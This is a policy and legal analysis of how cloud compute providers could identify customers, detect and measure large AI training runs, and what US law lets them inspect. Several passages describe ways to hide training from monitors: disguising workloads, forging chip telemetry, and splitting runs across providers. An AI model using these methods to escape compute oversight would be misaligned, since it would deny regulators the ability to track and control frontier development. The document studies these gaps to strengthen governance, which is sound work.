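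The identification duty had no compute threshold. It covered every US company that rented out basic computing services, including those that offered only free trials, and every US reseller. Each company had to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses from all prospective customers. If the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign, the company had to verify their identity. It had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers needed equivalent procedures, and US providers had to drop any that failed to comply.

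A second duty concerned AI. Whenever a provider knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department. "Knew" included being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by looking away. Its report had to give:

- the identity, address, owners and payment details of the customer;
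- the estimated number of operations in the training run, with its start and end dates;
- information on training practices, including the type of chip;
- the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights;
- any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code.

In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The investor had to report the deal if it had reason to believe the credits would go towards training a model of this kind. Cloud companies often invest in AI developers on such terms, so the example closed a real gap.

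As a safety measure, though, the proposal had large gaps. It did not apply to American developers, and so left out OpenAI and Anthropic. The required report covered the security of a model's weights but not tests for dangerous capabilities. If the department had ordered providers to cut off foreign customers involved in cyberattacks, they would have had 180 days from the decision to comply, which is long enough to finish a large training run.

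### Industry's objections

Microsoft had called for customer checks less than a year earlier. It now asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). Friedman also reported that the department received nearly 500 comments in all.

Many of the objections were about hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body of mostly small and medium-sized companies, pointed out that a provider has to check every customer to find out which ones are foreign. Another trade body, CCIA (2024), argued that hackers would get past the checks by using stolen identities or hijacking other people's machines. Both cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely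 to reduce abuse. The committee's members came from the industry, but the argument is a good one, because a hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon.

This argument is much weaker against checks on frontier training. It is hard to rent thousands of chips for several weeks with a stolen credit card, because the customer has to negotiate a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars. The trade body BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, recognised this difference and urged the department to split the rule in two. It said that customer checks could play an important part in AI policy if they concentrated on the most capable models, and suggested requiring reports only above a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations.

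The dispute over cost also depends on which customers are being checked. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that each check would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. It assumed at most 1,000 relevant new accounts per company per year, which looks far too low for a hyperscaler. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied with a survey of banks in which a single customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Checking every small website owner at that price would be ruinous. But $4,500 is less than a hundredth of 1% of the $50 million that Egan and Heim gave as the cost of training GPT-4. The delay might matter more to a frontier developer than the cost, though a provider could do the checks while negotiating the contract.

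Other objections concerned the reports on training runs. The proposal defined the models covered partly by whether they "could be used to aid or automate" aspects of a cyberattack, and left the technical conditions for later. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that almost any model could meet that description, so providers would have to report every foreign customer's AI work. It added that providers cannot see what customers run and often lack the staff to judge it. BSA thought the reports might break the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about their customers, and wanted customers to report directly to the government instead. That would be simpler, but the government would lose the independent source of information it had involved providers to get. As a compromise, the customer could report and the provider could confirm that the stated size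 of the training run was plausible.

CCIA also challenged the legal basis. Both executive orders relied on an emergency powers law that concerns foreign transactions, but in practice providers would have had to collect information on Americans dealing with other Americans. Congress could settle the legal question with a statute.

Amazon warned that the rule could drive foreign customers to foreign providers (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). American, Japanese and German trade groups asked the Commerce Department to consider limiting the AI reports to countries of concern (CCIA, *IaaS Multi Association Letter*, 2024). *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) suggested that developers should report to their own governments, which could then share selected information. Under this proposal, American cloud companies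 would only confirm that a developer had given notice.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024. But in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the reports on training runs. His own 2021 order on identity checks did not depend on Biden's. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. The department has since used export controls to deal with foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

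### How far the banking analogy holds

Checking identities should be easier for compute providers than for banks. A bank has to find a few criminals among millions of customers, whereas a hyperscaler probably has so few frontier-scale customers that its staff could examine each one and a regulator could read every report. In this respect, customer checks should work better for compute than they have for banking, where results have been poor.

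Deciding what to report is harder. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Criminal statutes define the underlying offences, such as fraud and drug trafficking, and banks have learned from decades of prosecutions what they look like. Almost nothing comparable exists for unsafe training runs. Training a dangerous model is not in itself a crime, and researchers disagree about which models are dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security had no red flags of its own for recognising the training runs it wanted reported, and asked the public to suggest some.

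Without a definition, a provider can only guess. The experience of banks suggests that it would report every large customer if the penalties were heavy and nobody if they were light. From reports on every large customer, the government would learn little beyond who those customers were. Even with a good report, the government might not know what to do. A suspicious payment can lead to an investigation and a trial, but Allison and Triolo doubted that the information in the 2024 proposal would be enough for officials to judge a risk or decide how to respond.

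Legislators could remove much of this difficulty by giving developers duties that a provider can check. Banks must report any cash deposit of more than $10,000, whatever they think of the customer, and the rule works because the amount is easy to check. A provider could report just as easily that a developer lacked the kind of licence or training notice proposed by Microsoft and by Heim and colleagues.

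## What a compute provider can see of a customer's workload

Most proposals give compute providers duties that begin when a customer trains a model above a certain size. To carry out those duties, a provider must know whether the customer is training a model and how much compute the job has used. Heim and colleagues call these tasks workload classification and compute accounting, and in 2024 they thought providers could probably do both with data they already held. Experiments in 2026 mostly support this view, although the jobs were far smaller than a frontier training run.

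### What providers already record

Providers collect technical data to bill customers, keep machines working and catch fraud. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and compared the privacy policies of large and small companies. Apart from the identity details customers give, the data fall into four groups.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
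|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, because the provider assigns the chips |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service running | Yes, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| Machine | How busy the chips are, how fast data moves through their memory | Some do | Yes, probably at a similar cost |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not arise |

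A provider can learn something about a customer's workload from the contract alone. In 2024, a request for tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network made it much more likely that the customer was planning a large training run. Such a request is weaker evidence of training now that OpenAI spends about half its compute on inference, but the provider can still use it to pick out the few customers to look at.

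### How training differs from inference

During training, each group of chips works on its own batch of data. It makes predictions in a "forward pass", then works out how each weight should change in a "backward pass", which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The groups combine their results over the network, update the weights and start on the next batch together. In a large run, this cycle takes about a second. Inference needs only the forward pass, and chips serving different users don't need to exchange results.

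Training and inference differ in ways that are visible from outside the chips. A training cluster sends a great deal of data between its machines and relatively little to the internet. Its power draw rises when thousands of chips compute at the same time and falls when they wait for the network. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caused swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Over hours, though, training draws power more steadily than inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as running thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while inference power demand varies randomly.

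*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which cloud engineers measured power use in their own data centres. The study found that training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, because all the machines peaked at once, while inference left about 21%.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In this stage of training, the model produces many answers, and software scores them and adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, so a provider that looked only at each chip's activity could mistake part of a training run for a service to users. Network records would help, since answers to users leave the data centre and training answers mostly stay inside it.

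### Tests of automated classification

Heim and colleagues cited software that had sorted AI workloads by type with 95% accuracy, but they thought a 5% error rate might be too high when each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator. They also warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did better with nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models and trained a program to distinguish ML training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It did about as well on a chip model not included in its training data.

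Even a 3% false-positive rate would be a nuisance. The program classified 30 seconds at a time, and a day contains 2,880 such periods, so a chip that did nothing but inference could produce nearly 90 false flags a day. A provider would have to wait for a sustained pattern before acting, which would not help if the program consistently misclassified one customer's job.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work in twenty ways. When the job ran on several chips, the program still detected it at least 99.6% of the time. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the program and used a method that was unfamiliar to the new version. The result for several chips matters more for frontier training, although the largest jobs in the experiment used only eight.

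The nine readings come from the chip itself, so the method fails if someone can forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of job. Their program sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. Training stood out mainly because the weight update, which depends on memory speed, briefly lowers the power draw.

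Both of these programs learned from examples of training, so they could miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a program only what the permitted work looked like and had it flag anything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the "permitted" work for reference, the monitor can miss later training with no sign that it is failing. The model in this experiment had 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

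A single power meter for a whole building might be enough to detect AI training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked well, and in small-scale tests, training with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The method detects the regular rhythm of the training cycle, so another job with a similar rhythm would also trigger a false alarm. It still needs to be tested on a real data centre.

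The experiments with meters and probes assume an outside inspector who does not trust the data centre's operator. A provider checking on an outside customer is better placed than such an inspector, because it owns the building and can fit a meter to any cable. But when Google trains its own models, it is both the building's owner and the company under inspection.

Heim and colleagues would have staff investigate any mismatch between the software's classification of a workload and what the customer had declared, rather than let the software decide. This seems practical for the few customers at frontier scale, even if the software is imperfect.

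### Estimating the compute used

The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the job actually achieves. Suppose a customer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and the job achieves 40% of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

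100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about three times a threshold of 10^26, which the run would pass after 29 days.

The provider can take the number of chips, their type and the hours of use from its own bills. Only utilisation is uncertain, and a provider that knows nothing about it can assume 100% to get an upper limit, in this case 7.8 × 10^26 operations. The uncertainty hardly matters for a customer this large, because utilisation would have to fall below 13% to keep the run under the threshold. But if the customer used 20,000 chips for the same 90 days, the run would take 6.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and 1.6 × 10^26 at 100%, so the provider would need measurements from the machines to tell whether it had passed the threshold.

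Those measurements are easy to misread. A common counter shows how much of the time a chip is busy, not how close it comes to its peak speed. A chip may be busy 80% of the time but achieve only 40% of its peak because it spends much of that time moving data, so a provider that put 80% into the formula would get twice the correct answer. The number format also matters, because the figure of 10^15 applies to 16-bit numbers and an H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. A provider can't calculate the total from its electricity use either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone limit the possible amount of computing only weakly, because the energy per operation varies so much.

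A provider can also check the total against what the developer declares. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 52 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, the same as in the example. If the developer declared a model a tenth of that size, trained on the same data, it would account for only about a tenth of those operations, and the provider would want to know what the rest were for.

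A customer's heavy compute use might have an innocent explanation, such as trial runs or inference. Someone also has to decide which of these activities count towards a model's compute total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that a badly designed count could discourage responsible risk management. For instance, if safety tests counted, a developer just under the threshold would have a reason to run fewer of them. A provider cannot settle such questions from its own data, because it can measure the chips' activity but not the purpose of that activity.

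### What stays hidden

A provider that knows the type and size of a job still knows very little about the model. It cannot see the training data. Executive Order 14110 set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a provider could not have identified those models from chip-hours or power draw.

A compute provider cannot see what a customer's model can do. Two training runs of 3 × 10^26 operations would look much the same on the bill even if only one produced a model that could help design a weapon.

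Compute providers can see almost nothing of a customer's safety tests. A developer tests a model by giving it questions or tasks and examining the answers. On the hardware, this is ordinary inference, usually a small amount, and the provider sees neither the questions nor the answers. Safeguards are also hard to see. Many developers run a second, smaller model that screens users' requests for dangerous content. The provider might notice some extra inference but could not tell that it was screening, or whether the screening worked.

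The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that devices that measure power and network traffic cannot reveal what a computation is about. Reading the customer's files would reveal more, where contracts and privacy law allow it. But the board also notes that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Evidence about safety has to come mainly from people who test the model rather than from the company that rents out the chips.

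### Bare-metal rental and confidential computing

How much a provider sees also depends on what it rents out. Usually the customer rents a virtual machine, and the provider's software runs underneath it and can read the chips' counters. Some customers instead rent "bare metal", a whole physical machine on which they install their own system software. The provider then has no software inside the machine. The provider can ask for the counter readings, but the customer's software would supply them and could alter them.

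*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that cloud customers did not control the underlying system software. Their 98.2% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about bare-metal rental, where customers can control that software, unless chipmakers build tamper-proof counters.

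The provider would still know which machines the customer had, how much power they drew and how much data passed between them. Heim and colleagues think this is enough to inform an estimate of the compute used, and in the worked example it would be more than enough.

Confidential computing deliberately limits what a provider can see. Chips with this feature, such as the H100, keep a customer's code and data encrypted or isolated during processing, so the provider cannot inspect them even with full administrative control of the machine. This helps protect developers whose model weights are worth billions, but it may also remove some of the more detailed readings of chip activity.

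The same feature could let a customer prove things that a provider cannot otherwise check, because the chip can produce a signed record of the software it ran. For example, a developer and an outside evaluator could agree on a testing program, then the developer would supply the model and the evaluator would supply the questions. The chip would release only the score, so the developer would not see the questions and the evaluator would not see the weights.

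According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the newest chips already make some checks of this kind possible, though probably not securely enough to withstand every state. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these techniques still needed full testing in commercial use. A signed score would show that a particular model had taken a particular test, but not that the test was a good one or that the developer later released the same model.

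### Work divided among providers

A provider can count only the work on its own machines. If a developer divided the training run in the worked example equally among four providers, each would count about 7.8 × 10^25 operations and conclude that the run was below the threshold. This could happen even if the developer wasn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several companies, so no single provider knows how much compute either uses.

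Seferis and Fist, like Egan and Heim, propose that providers share information about large jobs. Providers could report to a central body and identify each customer by number instead of name. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, which would keep the exchange manageable.

However, the reports would have to start well below the threshold. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would want its model within about 18 months, because a later one would be out of date. At 40% utilisation, roughly 5,300 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in that time. Reports would therefore have to cover customers with far fewer chips than a frontier developer uses, and there are many more such customers. This is also why Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both the total compute a customer uses and how fast the customer is using it.

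Adding up a workload split across providers works only if they all recognise the custom­er as the same one, so a shell company or a careless reseller could make the total wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a developer can also rent data centres in other jurisdictions. A provider there might report to a different government, or to none.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal for audited logs

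An AI developer knows what all the chips it uses are doing, whichever company owns them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes that the developer keep the records and an outside auditor check them. The proposal is meant to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and to let developers prove that they have moved it.

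1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours, the use of one AI chip for one hour. Each entry also records the user, the type of chip and the time, and where relevant the model, code or data.
2. AI systems and staff classify each workload by whether it contributes to capabilities research. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how many chips were idle.
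3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. It also explains its methods, estimates its error rate and describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. The auditor verifies the disclosure.

In an example from Dean and Larsen, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to screening for misuse, and 4% to other research. Another 7% is idle, and the last 2% serves customers whose conversations the company also uses for training. A compute provider could not produce this breakdown, because an experiment to make a model more capable and an experiment to make it safer can look identical from outside.

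*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the auditor has to establish both that the compute it can see matches the developer's published allocation and that the developer has no compute it cannot see. Providers could help to find hidden compute even though they cannot classify research. If the bills from a developer's providers came to ten million GPU-hours and its log contained nine million, the auditor would know that one million were missing from the log. Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly use their own data centres, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as records of chip purchases and electricity use.

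Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. In the post announcing the proposal, they wrote that they had published quickly and were not very confident in any particular detail (Larsen and Dean, 2026), so the 6% is best taken as a target.

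An audit that accurate could easily distinguish a company that spent 64% of its compute on capabilities research from one that had cut back to 20%. It would be much less useful for enforcing a threshold on single training runs. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of that is about 100,000, the same number as in the worked example. A hidden cluster of that size could pass 10^26 operations in 29 days.

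## Legal and contractual limits on inspecting workloads

Dean and Larsen's auditor sees a developer's logs because the developer agrees to show them. Without such an agreement, a compute provider can check a customer only as far as the law and their contract allow. The rules differ for account data, usage data and content. Account data identify the customer and its means of payment. Usage data record machine activity, such as chip-hours and power draw. Content is whatever the customer stores or processes, including its code, training data and model weights.

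### The Stored Communications Act

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018). According to Lawfare, the Act covers electronic communication services and remote computing services. Remote computing services store or process data for the public, so a company that rents out AI chips most naturally fits this category.

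The Act does little to stop a provider from inspecting stored communications. It makes unauthorised access to them a crime but exempts access that the provider authorises. It also does not limit how long a provider may keep its records. It mainly restricts what the provider may disclose to others, especially the government.

| | Account data | Usage data | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the provider look at it? | Yes | Yes | The Act allows it, but contracts usually don't |
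| May the provider volunteer it to the government? | Only under an exception | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| May the provider give it to a private party? | Yes | Yes | Only under an exception |
| What does the government need to demand it? | A subpoena for name, address and payment details; a court order or warrant for the rest | A subpoena for session times and types of service; a court order or warrant for the rest | In practice, a warrant |

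A provider may disclose any of the three with the customer's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The emergency exception might cover a model that was helping with an attack in progress, but it would be very unlikely to cover a training run with two months left.

So a hyperscaler that noticed an unannounced frontier training run could not simply tell the Commerce Department, even if it reported only chip-hours. It could tell another provider, because the Act lets companies give customer records, but not content, to anyone outside government. The information-sharing Seferis and Fist propose would therefore be easier to arrange through a private body than a public one.

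The government's powers to demand data are also poorly suited to AI safety. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a court order for detailed usage records requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and training a large model without notifying anyone is not a crime unless a legislature makes it one.

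California's SB 1047 would have faced the same obstacle. It would have let the attorney general ask cluster operators for customer records, but federal law requires at least a subpoena unless the customer consents. Congress could fix this by adding an exception, as it did for reports of child sexual abuse material. Otherwise, providers would need their customers' consent. The Act does not prevent Google from reporting on DeepMind, because a company that supplies its own laboratory is not serving the public.

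### European data protection and trade secrets

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about people, not companies. It covers the home addresses of a developer's directors and any personal details in the training data, but not a company's chip-hours as such. A cloud company usually handles personal data in a customer's files as a "processor", which must follow the customer's instructions unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. An EU statute could therefore authorise an inspection of those files, but an American regulator's order would generally not be enough on its own.

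Trade-secret law protects valuable information, such as model weights and training methods, only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that let outsiders read this information would therefore need strict confidentiality terms. Anthropic would have a further reason to object to inspection by Google or Amazon, because both build competing models.

### When a provider's search becomes the government's

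Congress can amend its own statutes but cannot override the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the government may violate the amendment if it requires compute providers to inspect their customers' data. She says a provider that is forced to inspect content may become the government's agent. Customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, and accepting a provider's standard terms may not amount to consent.

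The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private parties acting for their own reasons. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of Federal Express opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at what the employees had already found.

The law is less clear on when a company begins to act for the state. Some federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others ask whether the government compelled the search. The closest precedents for compute providers concern child abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020, one appeals court held that Google acted as a private party when it scanned users' files, because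 no statute required the scan.

Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would probably have passed this test, since it required providers to report training runs they knew about but did not require them to search for any. An order to examine training data would be different, because the large providers show no public sign of doing this now and could hardly claim a business reason for starting once a law required it.

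The Supreme Court's decision in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) supports her on this point. Federal rules required railways to take blood and urine samples from staff after serious accidents, and the Court treated the tests as government searches even though private companies carried them out. It took the same view of other tests that the rules permitted but did not require, because the government had removed the legal barriers to them and made clear that it wanted the results. A law that allowed providers to inspect content, without requiring them to, might therefore still implicate the Fourth Amendment.

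If a company's software flagged a suspicious training run, government investigators in some states might also need a warrant to open the files behind it. Investigators may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not go beyond it, and appeals courts disagree on whether opening a flagged file that no employee has looked at exceeds the company's search.

### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

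Even when the government is responsible for obtaining data, doing so counts as a search only if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy or on property. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A compute provider's invoices look very similar to these records.

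In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to mobile phone location records. These records reveal a person's movements in great detail, and people don't really choose to share them, because modern life is difficult without a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to obtain Google's location data for phones within 150 metres. They eventually obtained about two hours of data on Okello Chatrie. The Court held by six votes to three that this was a search but left open whether the warrant made it lawful, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

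*Chatrie* came after Lu's article and strengthens her argument about content. The Court's official summary compares location history to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Training data and model weights on a rented server fit that comparison easily. Customers who encrypt them have an even stronger claim, although the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Lu discusses, has argued that encryption does not create a right to privacy.

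Account and usage data are much less likely to have this protection. Lu herself expects the third-party doctrine to cover compute purchases and usage logs, and *Chatrie* still distinguishes location data from phone numbers and bank records. According to NC Criminal Law, the ruling casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information generally. But a developer's chip-hours reveal its business plans rather than personal details such as medical visits, so they are a poor candidate for another exception to the doctrine.

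Very detailed readings might be a harder case. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police had searched a house when they measured its heat from outside. That ruling depended heavily on the special protection of the home, and a provider measures its own machines in its own building. A developer could still argue that it had been searched if the government required second-by-second power readings to work out what the developer was training.

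### Inspections for safety

The biggest gap in Lu's argument is that she does not consider administrative searches, which regulators carry out to enforce safety rules rather than to investigate crimes. Courts often allow these without suspicion of any particular business. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court said that housing inspectors needed a warrant if an occupant refused them entry, but that a judge could issue one on general grounds such as the age and condition of the buildings in the area. In *Skinner*, the Court decided that the railway tests were government searches but upheld them because of the need to prevent accidents.

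In a few "closely regulated" industries, inspectors need no warrant, provided a statute limits their discretion. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries (alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards), and cloud computing would not obviously qualify as another.

*Patel* is also the most useful precedent for customer records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand. The Court struck down the requirement to show them because a hotel that refused could be punished before anyone neutral had reviewed the request. It did not object to the duty to keep registers. A law on compute providers could meet this standard by letting providers challenge a demand for records before complying.

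A legislature would be wise to require a warrant of the kind in *Camara* for inspecting content. Compelled inspection would then have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge if the statute defined its safety purpose and limited what inspectors could read, but a standing order to scan every customer's files would not. Lu is right that compelled access is in many cases a search under the Fourth Amendment, but such a search can still be constitutional.

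### Compelled decryption

Some customers keep their own encryption keys or use confidential computing, which hides their data from the provider even during processing. To inspect these workloads, a provider might have to build a backdoor into its own security. Lu argues that a law requiring this would violate the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and she regards a provider's encryption as part of its public promise of privacy. A general order to write a backdoor would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and she thinks it would fail that test.

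No court has settled the question. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the dispute was resolved.

This is the weaker half of Lu's article. Her main precedents, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, involved academics who wanted to publish encryption code, and the appeals court later withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion. Courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that is merely functional. Software inside a data centre looks much more like functional code, although Lu replies that it can be both.

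Better reasons not to require a backdoor are that thieves could use it to steal model weights, which providers are supposed to protect, and that regulators usually don't need it. The developer has the keys, and a regulator can demand information from the developer directly. None of the main proposals for compute providers would require a backdoor. Lu worries that the 2024 proposal could have led to one, because its reporting duty depended partly on a model's capabilities.

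### What cloud contracts allow

In practice, contracts restrict providers more than the Stored Communications Act does. Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, except to comply with the law. Microsoft denies its staff access by default, and says it builds no backdoors and answers only valid legal demands. Google's terms are looser. Lu reports that Google may process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services, though it must also maintain its security measures, including encryption.

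Amazon, Google and Microsoft all publish acceptable-use rules and can suspend customers who break them. Amazon's rules forbid illegal activity and uses that promote violence, terrorism "or other serious harm", and Amazon reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. Google forbids illegal or invasive uses and the spread of viruses. Microsoft has a separate code of conduct for its AI services, which requires customers to have human oversight and access controls.

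These rules would support action against a customer that was plainly building a weapon, but they do not require anyone to announce a training run or test a model for dangerous capabilities. Audit rights mostly belong to customers, who can use them to check the provider's security. The customers that matter most, OpenAI and Anthropic, also negotiate their own contracts, so the published terms are only a starting point for them.

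### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 show how much a provider can learn about a customer's use of its services under terms like these. In May, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud services that other companies supplied.

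On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The report described the collection and analysis of millions of calls a day, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) notes that The Guardian worked with +972 Magazine and Local Call. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so on 15 August the company opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

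The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the customer's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

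Microsoft had made those commitments itself, and the Stored Communications Act would not have made it a crime for the company to inspect the data. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised the final report because nobody had examined the military's data. Microsoft acted without that examination because it could disable a service on the basis of its contract and partial evidence, without having to prove in court what the files contained.

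The case is less encouraging about detection. Microsoft's first review found nothing, and the company learned where to look only from journalists with outside sources. Fifty days passed between the article and the decision, long enough for a large training run to exceed 10^26 operations.

Cutting off the service may not have stopped the activity either. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* refers to press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. In the summary, which completed the inquiry in June 2026, Microsoft also promises stricter checks before national security contracts and describes a new channel for employees to report concerns. It does not announce any right to inspect customers' content.

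### Clauses for a safety regime

To enforce safety requirements on AI developers, providers would need contract terms that go well beyond today's:

1. The customer consents to the provider giving specified account and usage records to a named regulator. This would satisfy the Stored Communications Act.
2. The customer declares the purpose and expected size of any large workload, and updates the declaration if its plans change.
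3. The provider may collect specified machine readings and keep them for a fixed period, even when it rents out bare metal.
4. An independent assessor may examine code, data or test results on stated grounds and under a duty of confidentiality.
5. The provider may suspend service if the customer refuses to cooperate.
6. Anyone who resells the compute must impose the same terms.

The fourth clause gives access to an assessor partly because the Stored Communications Act protects content at a remote computing service only if the provider lacks authority to access it for purposes beyond storage and processing. In a 2024 murder case, the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. Yamada's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications* describes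 a brief urging the California Supreme Court to reject that reading.

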